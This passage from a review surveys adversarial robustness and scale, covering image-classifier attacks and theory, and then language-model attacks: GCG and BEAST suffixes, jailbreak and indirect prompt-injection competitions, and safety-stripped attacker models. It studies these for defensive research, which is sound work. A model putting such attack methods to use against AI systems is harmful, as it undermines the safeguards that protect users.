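The CIFAR-10 record has risen little since then. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reached 74.97% in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, using a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and learns how they relate. Training the model five times as long raised its score from 72.17% to 74.97%. The exponent from Debenedetti and colleagues would have predicted only about 73.3%, so vision transformers may gain more from compute than the WideResNets in the scaling studies. The new model also had fewer parameters and used fewer distinct training pictures than the 2024 record holder. On CIFAR-100, though, the best score was only 44.07%.

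*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the 2024 model from Bartoldson and colleagues as first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10. But the leaderboard only covers submitted models, so the top entry may be unchanged partly because of a lack of interest.

The best evidence that scale helps comes from ImageNet, where the pictures are larger than in CIFAR-10 and the usual limit on changes is half as big, at 4/255. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a vision transformer with about a billion parameters on a huge collection of web images. To save compute, they did most of the training on pictures only 84 pixels wide, with two or three attack steps instead of the ten usual for CIFAR-10 models. This classifier, mentioned earlier, is right on 83.9% of ordinary pictures and 71% under attack. It beat the previous record by 11.4 points, more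 than the CIFAR-10 record rose between late 2020 and 2025.

It is hard to predict future gains from this jump because the model was larger, the training data was much bigger and the training schedule was new. Model size alone probably explains little of the jump, since Wang, Li and colleagues got 69.8% with the next smaller size. Bartoldson and colleagues said their scaling results still needed testing on ImageNet. If earlier ImageNet models just had too little data, this may have been a large gain that nobody can repeat.

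Robust models are usually less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered pictures. In a comparison of published models, *VanillaBench* (2026) found that robust CIFAR-10 models scored 4.8 to 7.8 points lower on these pictures than ordinary models of the same design. Scale seems to reduce this loss. The transformer from Wu and colleagues gets 95.76% of unaltered pictures right, slightly more than the ordinary classifier on RobustBench, although the best ordinary models now get close to 100%.

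All these gains came from adversarial training. Ordinary large-scale training doesn't seem to bring the same protection. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, used PGD to make small changes to pictures shown to LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, two open models from 2023 and 2024 that answer questions about images. The changes made both models less accurate. Llama was less accurate on unaltered pictures but lost less accuracy under attack, so better ordinary performance didn't mean better robustness. The study covers only two models, both now old.

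### Changes that the model did not train against

A limit on each pixel is only one way to define a small change. The limit of 8/255 is an ℓ∞ limit, which caps the change to each colour value. An ℓ2 limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can change some pixels more by changing others less. An ℓ1 limit caps the sum of the sizes of the changes, so the attacker can concentrate nearly all of the change in a few pixels.

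Robustness to one kind of change partly carries over to others. Wang, Li and colleagues report that the large ImageNet model scored 71.0% under ℓ∞ attacks, 70.4% under ℓ2 attacks and 46.7% under ℓ1 attacks. These scores are hard to compare directly because each depends on how large a change the attack may make. But the model also beat the previous records by 14.2 points for ℓ2 and 12.9 points for ℓ1, so scaling up helped with all three kinds of attack.

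How much robustness carries over from one kind of attack to another also depends on the model's design. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) trained models against ℓ∞ attacks only. Small changes to the training schedule and to the models' design, mainly in the first layers that process the image, made them more robust to those attacks. The changes helped even more against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, which were not used in training. But *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard against all three kinds of attack and concluded that testing against only one can hide a model's worst failures.

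A model that resists small changes may have learned to see more as people do, and could then cope with larger changes too. The invalid pictures give this some support, since people and the model often made the same mistakes on them. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on four robust ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They searched an image generator's output for pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, with one answering "lion", for example, and the other "race car". This produced 1,008 pictures. Sixty people took part in the study, and ten of them judged each picture by choosing between the two classifiers' answers.

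Each classifier matched people's answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures made so that it and another classifier would disagree. The average had to be 50%, because whenever two classifiers give opposite answers, exactly one of them matches the person's. But a classifier that classified the pictures as people do would have scored far above the others, and none did. Ambiguity in the pictures doesn't explain this, because the majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, and the classifiers stayed near 50% even on pictures where all ten people agreed.

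The search had targeted these four classifiers, so Reznik and colleagues also tried 17 other robust models on the same pictures. These models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among the 17, there was no significant link between a model's robust accuracy and its agreement with people.

Reznik and colleagues think this happens because adversarial training only constrains a model's answers very close to its training pictures. It requires the answer to stay the same within 4/255 of a photograph of a lion, but doesn't specify where the boundary between lions and race cars should be. If they are right, using more compute to raise the usual robustness score would do little to bring a model's categories closer to people's. The study covers only models trained against one kind of small change. Reznik and colleagues suggest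 that a different training goal, such as learning what pictures of each category look like as a whole, might work better.

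## Why do adversarial examples persist?

Even the best CIFAR-10 model misclassifies about a quarter of attacked images, and researchers disagree about why. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possibilities. A robust classifier may not exist. If one does, finding it may take too much training data or too much computation, or researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet. Extra compute cannot help in the first case, and in the others its value depends on how fast the requirements grow.

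### Does a robust classifier exist?

The main reason for doubt is the geometry of spaces with many dimensions. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), using an artificial task in 500 dimensions. The task was to tell whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. They trained a small network on 50 million points, tested it on 20 million more and saw no errors. But a deliberate search found errors that were on average only 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

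They proved that even a tiny error rate puts errors close to most points. If a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √d,

where d is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the probit function used earlier for accuracy under shift. For 500 dimensions, this gives the following limits.

| Share of the sphere misclassified | Largest possible average distance to an error |
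|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.27 |

Cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million only doubles the distance from a typical point to the nearest error. This is because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, whichever point is chosen as the pole. Errors are farthest from the other points when they form a cap around one pole. But in 500 dimensions, a cap covering 1% of a sphere of radius 1 reaches to within about 0.1 of the equator.

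The bound does not apply to a model that makes no errors. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network whose design suited the task, and with an unlimited supply of training points it learned a perfect solution. With only a million points, the same network made no errors on 20 million random test points, but 325 of its 500 internal coefficients were wrong, and an attacker could exploit them. More data therefore solved this problem, given the right design, but nobody knows of a similarly well-suited design for photographs.

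Some arguments apply even to classifiers that make no ordinary errors. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, whose argument Bubeck and colleagues discuss, assume that a smooth function turns random numbers into pictures. A small change to those numbers can then fool any classifier, though how much the picture changes depends on how sharply the function responds. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) and *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) belong to the same line of work. If such limits were tight for photographs, no amount of compute would help.

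The usual objection to explaining adversarial examples by a limit on all classifiers is that people recognise most of the pictures that fool networks. Such a limit would apply to human vision too, so it can't explain why networks do so much worse. Bubeck and colleagues infer that the function that turns random numbers into real pictures must be very sensitive to small changes in its input, which would make the limit too loose to matter. The raters' mistakes in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues showed that human vision isn't perfectly robust. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) also describes experiments in which people guessed a machine's wrong label for many adversarial images more often than chance. Still, people do well enough to show that a much more robust classifier is possible.

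Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, use geometry to describe how networks differ from people. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network classified it as, for example, a cat with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting "cats" varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 directions, whereas real photographs of one class varied in about 10. A set that spreads in almost every direction passes close to every picture, so a small change to any picture is enough to move it into the set. Among 18 networks, the more robust ones had smaller sets, but even the most robust network's set had about 250 dimensions.

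Training on web-sized data did not fix this. For CLIP, the sets filled more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, and were just as large for a meaningless string of letters as for "a photo of a bedroom". The comparison with people is less clear, because people can also recognise a cat under a layer of random noise, which varies in every direction. The figure of 10 therefore describes photographs of cats, not everything that people would call a cat. Smaller sets are also only correlated with robustness, and may be a result of it rather than its cause.

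### Network size

If a robust classifier exists, today's networks may be too small to represent it. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a version of this claim. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest slope of a function f anywhere:

Lip(f) = the largest value of |f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖ over all pairs of different inputs x and x′.

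If the constant is 2, moving the input by a distance of 0.1 can change the output by at most 0.2. A small constant therefore rules out sudden changes of answer. The law of robustness says that a network with p parameters that fits n noisy training points in d dimensions must have

Lip(f) ≥ c · √(nd/p),

where c depends on how closely the network fits the noise and includes some logarithmic factors.

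Here is a sketch of the proof for labels that are coin flips, +1 or −1. When the number of dimensions d is large, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant over most of the data, so it is very unlikely to match a mixture of random labels. The chance that a given function fits all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, so at least one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L². Rearranging this gives the law.

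CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures with 3,072 colour values each, so nd is about 154 million. With 10 million parameters, √(nd/p) is √15.4, or about 3.9. With 154 million parameters, it is 1. The calculation leaves out c, so neither figure is the slope of a real network, but their ratio shows that the minimum slope under the law is about four times as high for the smaller network as for the larger one. Halving the minimum slope takes four times as many parameters.

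The law gives a minimum size for a robust network, but doesn't guarantee that a network of that size will be robust. Training can still produce a steep function in a network large enough to represent a smooth one. Even a smooth fit may be useless. Bubeck and Sellke describe a function with n(d + 1) parameters that stores every training point and puts a smooth bump around each one. It fits the data perfectly with a small Lipschitz constant, but its output is zero far from the training points, so it gives no useful prediction for most new pictures.

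Results on CIFAR-10 also suggest that size isn't the only obstacle. The largest model from Bartoldson and colleagues has more than 300 million parameters, about twice the 154 million in the calculation, but is still far from robust. The comparison is loose because the model also trained on millions of synthetic pictures, which would raise n and the required size if it memorised them. Training compute grows with the number of parameters times the number of pictures, so memorising ten times as many pictures would take ten times as many parameters and about a hundred times the compute.

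For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimated that good robust models would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. The transformer that reached 71% under attack has about one billion, so the prediction is largely untested. Bubeck and Sellke call their estimate highly speculative, partly because it depends on the effective number of dimensions in real images, which may be far below the number of colour values. With 20 effective dimensions, nd for CIFAR-10 would be only one million, and almost every model in use would already be large enough.

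The theorem also assumes that some labels are noisy, that the network fits this noise, that its parameters aren't enormous, and that smooth functions vary little over the data. The law doesn't apply if training stops before the network fits the noise. Recent theory has relaxed some of the other assumptions. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the law for common two-layer networks with parameters of any size, up to a logarithmic factor. Three-layer networks with enormous parameters can break it. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the law from functions with smooth outputs to classifiers.

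For arbitrary data, the known bound is much weaker. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses a bound that grows as n^(1/d). For CIFAR-10, that is 50,000^(1/3,072), or about 1.004, so the bound barely constrains how large a network must be. The paper attempts to link the law to robust accuracy on new data, which Bubeck and Sellke had left as an open problem.

### Training data

A large enough network may still have too few examples to learn from. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues showed this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), using two classes of points in d dimensions. The classes are round clouds centred on θ and −θ. Each coordinate of θ is about 1 in size, while the noise in each coordinate is about d^(1/4), or 7.4 when d is 3,072, so any single coordinate is almost useless for telling the classes apart.

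One labelled example is still enough for a classifier to reach 99% accuracy if the noise is a small enough multiple of d^(1/4). The classifier uses the example as an estimate of θ. It multiplies each coordinate of a new point by the matching coordinate of the estimate, adds up the products, and predicts the class from the sign of the total. The estimate is badly wrong in most coordinates, but the errors mostly cancel when thousands of them are added together. An attacker can stop them from cancelling by moving every coordinate slightly in the direction that pushes the total towards the wrong class. If each coordinate can move by ε, the attacker can shift the total by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the classifier's weights, and most of that sum comes from noise.

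Averaging n examples shrinks the noise in the weights by a factor of √n. The classifier withstands the attack once n reaches about ε²√d, so with a fixed ε, four times as many dimensions require twice as many examples. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm in this setting can succeed with far fewer examples, however much computing power it uses.

Their experiments supported the same conclusion. A network trained on CIFAR-10 classified almost all of its training pictures correctly even under attack, but only 47% of attacked test pictures. On a dataset of more than 600,000 pictures of house numbers, accuracy on unaltered pictures stopped improving after far fewer training examples than accuracy on attacked pictures did.

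How much extra data robustness requires depends heavily on the type of data. If every coordinate is either +1 or −1, a classifier can first round each value to the nearer one. This erases any change smaller than 1, so one training example is again enough. In practice, rounding helped on MNIST, whose digits are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

The data needed for robustness can also be easier to obtain than the theorem suggests. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into wrong answers and answers that change under attack. Measuring the second part doesn't require labels, so unlabelled pictures can provide much of the extra training data. Synthetic pictures also helped in the scaling studies described earlier, so developers can use compute to generate some of the data.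 Bubeck and colleagues proved that, under fairly general assumptions, if a robust classifier exists, it can be found from relatively few examples. However, their method may take exponential time, which would make computation the obstacle instead of data.

### Computation

Bubeck and colleagues built a task where a large class of algorithms cannot avoid this difficulty. They hid two well-separated classes in a few randomly chosen directions of a high-dimensional bell curve, so that many averages calculated from the data match those of an ordinary bell curve. A simple linear rule separates the classes, but small changes to the input make it fail. A robust classifier also exists, and a modest number of examples contains enough information to identify it.

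The result covers algorithms that learn from averages over the data, including gradient descent, which is used to train nearly all neural networks. The number of steps these algorithms need grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If it doubled with each dimension, for example, ten times the compute would handle only about three more dimensions. In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018), Bubeck, Lee and colleagues later built a task for which there is a classifier that tolerates changes about as large as the examples themselves. They proved that learning this task robustly is hard if a standard assumption in cryptography holds.

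These tasks were designed to be hard, so they show only that robust learning can be intractable. Nobody has shown that it is intractable for recognising photographs. Human vision suggests it isn't, since evolution and childhood learning together produced a fairly robust classifier with finite resources, though nobody knows how much computation that took.

Computational hardness can also help the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs tasks where adversarial examples exist but attackers with limited compute have little chance of finding them. A system with this property could be safe in practice without being robust to every possible input. No one has yet built an image classifier with this property, and attackers can usually find an adversarial example for an ordinary network with a few steps of gradient descent.

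### Fragile but useful features

Some researchers think that ordinary training produces fragile classifiers because fragile patterns improve accuracy. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, such as a score for how furry a picture looks. A feature is useful if it correlates with the right label, and non-robust if a small permitted change to the input can remove or reverse that correlation. Training for accuracy does not distinguish between robust and non-robust useful features.

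They tested this with deliberately mislabelled pictures. For each CIFAR-10 training picture, they chose another class at random and changed the picture slightly until an ordinary network classified it as that class. They then labelled the picture with the new class, so a picture that still looked like a dog to people might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures. Nearly all the labels would look wrong to a person, but the new network classified 63.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing.

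A harder version of the experiment relabelled every class in a fixed way, for example by labelling all dogs as cats. The visible content of the pictures was now consistently paired with the wrong label, yet the network still scored 43.7% on normal pictures. The small changes must therefore contain patterns that help identify real cats and dogs. This also explains why an attack on one network often works on another, since both have learned many of the same patterns.

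On this view, using more compute for ordinary training does not push a network to drop its fragile features. More data from the same source contains the same patterns, and a larger network may pick up more of them. This is consistent with the previous section, where ordinary large-scale training did not provide protection. Compute helps when developers use it to train for a different goal, as in adversarial training, which penalises reliance on features that an attacker can reverse.

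The theory doesn't cover every adversarial example. In a reply that Ilyas and colleagues discuss, Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that contain no useful patterns and don't transfer to other networks. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of trained parameters. A network could in principle lose these bugs without losing accuracy.

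Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that adversarial examples arise from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and a change to one disturbs others. In very small networks, they found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that adversarial training changed superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they tested only the effect of adversarial training on superposition, so it is uncertain whether superposition causes fragility in full-sized networks. If it does, larger networks might be more robust because they have more dimensions, unless they also represent more features.

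### Accuracy and robustness

If fragile features help a classifier, giving them up may make it less accurate. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that this can happen even in a simple setting. As an invented example, suppose one strong feature gives the right answer 90% of the time, and 10,000 weak features each have a spread of 1 but lean towards the right answer by only 0.03. Averaging the weak features reduces the spread to 0.01, a third of the lean, so the average is right 99.9% of the time.

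An attacker can reverse the lean by moving each weak feature by 0.06, a tiny change compared with the feature's normal spread. The average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A robust classifier has to ignore the weak features, which limits it to 90% accuracy. A larger network or more examples wouldn't change this, because the limit comes from how the data is distributed. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified transformer. Except in a special case, adversarial training lowers its ordinary accuracy by a fixed amount, even with unlimited data.

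*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proves that in some simple models, extra data at first helps ordinary training more than adversarial training, which widens the gap between them. It also shows when further data starts to close that gap.

It is less clear that photographs force a choice between accuracy and robustness. Ilyas and colleagues give an example in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but only adversarial training finds it. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) summarises Nakkiran's view that accuracy falls because the available classifiers are too simple. If so, larger networks should lose less accuracy. The CIFAR-10 transformer from Wu and colleagues gives this some support, since it lost little accuracy on unaltered pictures. People are also both accurate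 and fairly robust.

Part of the conflict between robustness and accuracy may come from how robustness is defined. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) argues that the usual definition conflicts with accuracy because it requires the same answer for every permitted change, even when the change alters what the picture shows, as in the invalid CIFAR-10 pictures. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a looser definition that lets a classifier fail on a small proportion of the permitted changes. This reduces the loss of accuracy and takes much less compute than adversarial training. The looser definition is a sensible target for random disturbances, but an attacker will search for the changes on which the classifier is allowed to fail.

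## Are larger language models harder to attack?

Howe and colleagues compared language models of different sizes, letting the attacker insert only a short string of tokens into a prompt, usually at the end. They also varied the compute used for attack and the compute used for defense.

Howe and colleagues got most of their results from Pythia, a family of models that differ in little except size because they were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text. As classifiers, these models have between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. They also tested Qwen2.5, a more capable family, at sizes from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

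The classifiers learned six tasks: spotting spam, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, picking the more helpful of two AI conversations, picking the more harmless of two, checking whether two passwords matched, and saying which of two words was longer. In a seventh task, Qwen2.5 models wrote free text and had to refuse harmful requests. Classification allowed a fairer comparison across sizes. Even the smallest Pythia model was right more than 85% of the time on four of the six tasks before any attack, while only the Qwen2.5 models with at least 3 billion parameters refused more than 90% of the harmful requests.

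The researchers used three attacks. RandomToken tries random strings until one works or the budget runs out. BEAST builds a string token by token, keeping the candidates that come closest to working. GCG, the strongest, uses the model's gradients to improve the string step by step, so it needs access to the model's internals.

### Size without safety training

On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference on the word-length task. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam.

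The exception was refusing harmful requests, where each larger Qwen2.5 model was more robust than the one below it. These were also the only models in the comparison that had already had safety training. Howe and colleagues think this training explains the result, since larger models learn more from each training example. Similarly, an earlier study that Canale cites found that models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, while models without that training did not. But safety training doesn't always make size an advantage. Canale also cites a comparison of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters in which size and robustness to jailbreaks were unrelated within each family.

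### Adversarial training at different sizes

Howe and colleagues next trained the classifiers on attacks. In each round, they attacked 200 training examples, added the results to a growing pool, and trained the model on a mix of 1,000 attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought the rate below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved, whereas image classifiers tend to lose some accuracy when they are made robust.

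Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more compute overall because each round takes more compute on a larger model. A large model that started out more robust than a small one kept its lead without extending it.

Defenders rarely know which attack is coming, so the researchers also tested the models on attacks that differed from those in training. Training on GCG attacks protected models of all sizes from BEAST, a weaker attack. But training on RandomToken attacks gave little protection from GCG. It lowered GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, and helped large models less.

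Moving the inserted string had a larger effect. The models had trained on strings at the end of the prompt. When the attacker put the string 90% of the way through instead, large models kept most of their robustness, while some small ones stopped improving. When the attacker put it at the beginning, no model was reliably robust. Size therefore helped only when the attack was similar to the one used in training, although the researchers ran the test with strings at the beginning only once because it was expensive.

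### When both sides double their compute

For a model of a given size, let D be the compute spent on adversarial training, and let A be the compute an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate. On logarithmic scales, Howe and colleagues fitted straight lines to A and D, which corresponds to

A = c · D^s,

where s is the slope of the line and c is a constant for that model. If s were 1, doubling D would also double A, and two sides that doubled their budgets together would stay level. The slope was below 1 at every model size.

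Suppose, as an invented example, that s is 0.5. Doubling the defence compute then raises the attack compute needed for a 2% success rate by a factor of only 2^0.5, or about 1.4, so an attacker who also doubles their compute will succeed more than 2% of the time. The defender must use four times as much compute to make the attacker need twice as much. The slopes were even less favourable to the defender when the attacker used a method or position that the training hadn't covered.

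The slope describes how the attacker's and defender's compute grow, but it doesn't determine which is larger. Defenders train once, while the study counts the attacker's compute separately for each input. On the spam task, adversarial training that used 0.001% of a Pythia model's pretraining compute cut one attack's success rate from 50% to under 10%. That attack used 0.0001% of pretraining compute on each email, a tenth of the compute used for the defence. Breaking thousands of emails this way would take far more compute than the defence, but an attacker who needs only one success might use much less than the defender.

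Howe and colleagues still think defence could gain the advantage in the long run, because the line shifts as models grow. Attacking a larger model takes more compute relative to the compute used to defend it. Each step of an attack runs the model, which takes more compute when the model is larger, and larger models also learn more from each attacked example. If the shift continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than defending it, even though the slope at each size stays below 1.

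This hope depends on developers building larger models as well as training existing ones for longer, and on extrapolating from fairly small classifiers and one kind of defence. Howe and colleagues note that ways of generating attacked examples with less compute could make the slope more favourable to defenders.

### Holding a target as models grow

Canale used the same data for the estimate mentioned earlier, that the defence compute needed to meet a fixed target grows as N^0.60, where N is model size. Canale preregistered the reanalysis, publishing the method and the rule for judging the result before looking at any outcomes. It covers eight Pythia sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two training runs each on the spam task. A model met the target when a 128-step GCG attack succeeded at most 10% of the time at two checkpoints in a row, and its ordinary accuracy had stayed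 within two points of its starting value.

All 16 runs met the target, and the exponent has a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. The largest model was about 340 times the size of the smallest and needed about 33 times as much defence compute, including the compute used to find attacked examples. Defence compute fell from about 0.3% to 0.03% of pretraining compute.

This is compatible with the slope below 1, because Howe and colleagues increased both budgets for a fixed model, while Canale increased the model's size and kept the number of attack steps fixed. A model ten times larger needs about four times the defence compute, but 128 steps of GCG against it take about ten times the attack compute, because the compute per step is proportional to the model's size.

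| | Same model, both budgets doubled | Model ten times larger, same 128-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defence compute | × 2 | × 4 |
| Attack compute | × 2 | × 10 |
| Attack success rate | Rises | Stays at 10% |

In the last column, all of the extra compute goes to running a larger model, so the attacker gains nothing from it. The defender's advantage would shrink if attackers could find strings that work on a small model and reuse them on a large one, as they often can with attacks on image classifiers.

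Other tasks gave similar exponents: 0.35 for film reviews, 0.40 for passwords and 0.49 for word length, though the last was too uncertain for Canale to classify. Changing the target to 5% or 20% gave exponents of 0.58 and 0.47 respectively. But after training against RandomToken, no model of any size met the 10% target on any of the four tasks. GCG's success rate never fell below 15%, so there was no exponent to estimate. The exponent depends on the particular defence as well as the particular risk, and a weak defence may never reach the target, however much compute is used.

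The setting is also narrow, because the models are small classifiers trained and tested on the same kind of attack. To keep compute similar across sizes, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest models for 60 rounds and the largest for five, and strengthened the attacks more slowly for the small models. Canale thinks this may have inflated the compute figures for small models and made the exponent look too low. Only the four smallest sizes had the same training schedule. They give an estimated exponent of 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the original estimate was too low.

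An exponent that is low among small models may also rise among larger ones. If the total compute an attack needs is a sum of parts that grow at different rates, the fastest-growing part eventually dominates, and a line fitted to small models underestimates the compute needed to attack large ones. The spam data curve slightly in this direction, but this could be due to chance.

### How success grows with effort

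Attackers' success follows more regular patterns than model size does. For Howe and colleagues, the odds of success, ρ/(1 − ρ), grew roughly as a power of the attack compute κ:

ρ/(1 − ρ) = 10^b · κ^a,

where ρ is the attack success rate and a and b are fitted constants. Suppose a is 0.5 and the attack succeeds 1% of the time. A hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by ten and raises success to about 9%. Another hundredfold takes it to about 50%, and a third to 91%. There is no point at which more effort suddenly starts or stops helping, so a low success rate against a small attack budget is weak evidence of safety against a large one.

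Other researchers have measured effort by the number of attempts. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Hughes and colleagues in which success followed a power law in the number of jailbreak attempts. If every attempt on a request has the same chance p of working, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n, which falls exponentially rather than as a power law. The paper also cites Schaeffer and colleagues, who showed how exponential curves for individual requests can combine into a power law.

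The reason is that some requests are much harder to break than others, so an attacker breaks the easy ones quickly and then slowly breaks more of the hard ones. Suppose the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of requests still unbroken after n attempts is then the average of (1 − p)^n, which equals 1/(n + 1). After 9 attempts 10% are unbroken, and after 99 attempts 1% are. If p were 0.5 for every request, only 0.2% would be unbroken after 9 attempts.

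Longer prompts can also make attacks more successful. One attack fills a long prompt with examples of a model behaving badly, and its success follows a power law in the number of examples. Larger models need fewer examples, according to Canale's summary of this work. Scale is therefore a disadvantage against this attack, perhaps because larger models learn better from examples in a prompt.

More capable models are still vulnerable to persistent attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules. Only about 3.4% of the attempts succeeded, but participants repeatedly got every model to show every targeted behaviour. Using a selected set of attacks, attackers could trigger close to 100% of the behaviours within ten queries for most models.

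*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models with prompt injections in emails, files and web pages. Successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. Participants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so real attackers would probably succeed less often.

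### The gap between attacker and target

Attackers can increasingly use language models to write their attacks. Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models to see how the abilities of each affect whether the attack succeeds. They removed the safety training from 22 open models so that these would not refuse, then had them write and revise persuasive prompts against 29 targets. An attack counted as successful if any of up to 25 attempts worked.

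They measured ability by MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Better attackers had higher scores, and most targets with higher scores were harder to break. What mattered most was the gap between the two scores, which they defined as

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score),

where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). For a typical target, they found

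logit(attack success rate) = 1.73 · δ − 0.79.

The formula gives the following success rates.

| Attacker's score | Target scores 40% | Target scores 60% | Target scores 80% | Target scores 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 31% | 8% | 2% |
| 80% | 91% | 71% | 31% | 10% |
| 90% | 98% | 91% | 65% | 31% |

If the attacker scores 60%, raising the target's score from 60% to 90% cuts the attack's success rate from 31% to 2%. If the attacker also improves to 90%, the rate returns to 31%. On this account, greater ability protects a model only while attackers lag behind, and each release of a better open model makes existing systems easier to break. The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62%, so the lower two rows are extrapolations.

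Panfilov and colleagues also used the formula to forecast how often human attackers will succeed. They assumed that a person's ability equals an exam score of 89.8%, which gives a success rate of about 11% against a model that scores 95%. This is a rough guess, because an exam score is a poor measure of how good someone is at manipulation, and people can reuse a trick that works on one request for others. Better attack methods also raise success rates across the whole curve.

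Safety training can matter more than ability. Four early Llama models from Meta were far more robust than expected from their scores, even against much more capable attackers. Panfilov and colleagues suspect this was due to their unusually heavy safety training. The Llama 2 models were also known for refusing harmless questions, so some of this robustness came with a loss of usefulness. Later Llama models returned to the general trend.

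*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found little correlation between the pretraining compute of chat models and their scores on tests of jailbreak resistance. The correlations were −0.15 with prompts written by people, −0.23 with prompts written by another model, and −0.09 with GCG. Higher scores meant safer models, so the models with more compute were slightly less robust. Ren and colleagues treat these correlations as low, and with compute estimates for only 21 models, they could easily be chance. Panfilov and colleagues cite the paper in support of the opposite trend, apparently because they took the negative sign to mean that attacks succeeded less often.

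Differences in method may explain part of the conflict. Ren and colleagues used ready-made attacks, whereas Panfilov and colleagues had attackers revise their prompts for each target. Weak models can also look robust because they cannot give a useful answer to a harmful request even when they do not refuse it.

Ren and colleagues found that robustness correlated with compute at 0.49 to 0.86 on older tests, which use fixed sets of tricky or altered sentences. Those tests mostly measured general ability. On one of them, scores on the altered sentences tracked ability about as closely as scores on the ordinary versions did. A developer could therefore report rising robustness on such a test without having made its models harder to jailbreak.

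### Measurements on larger models

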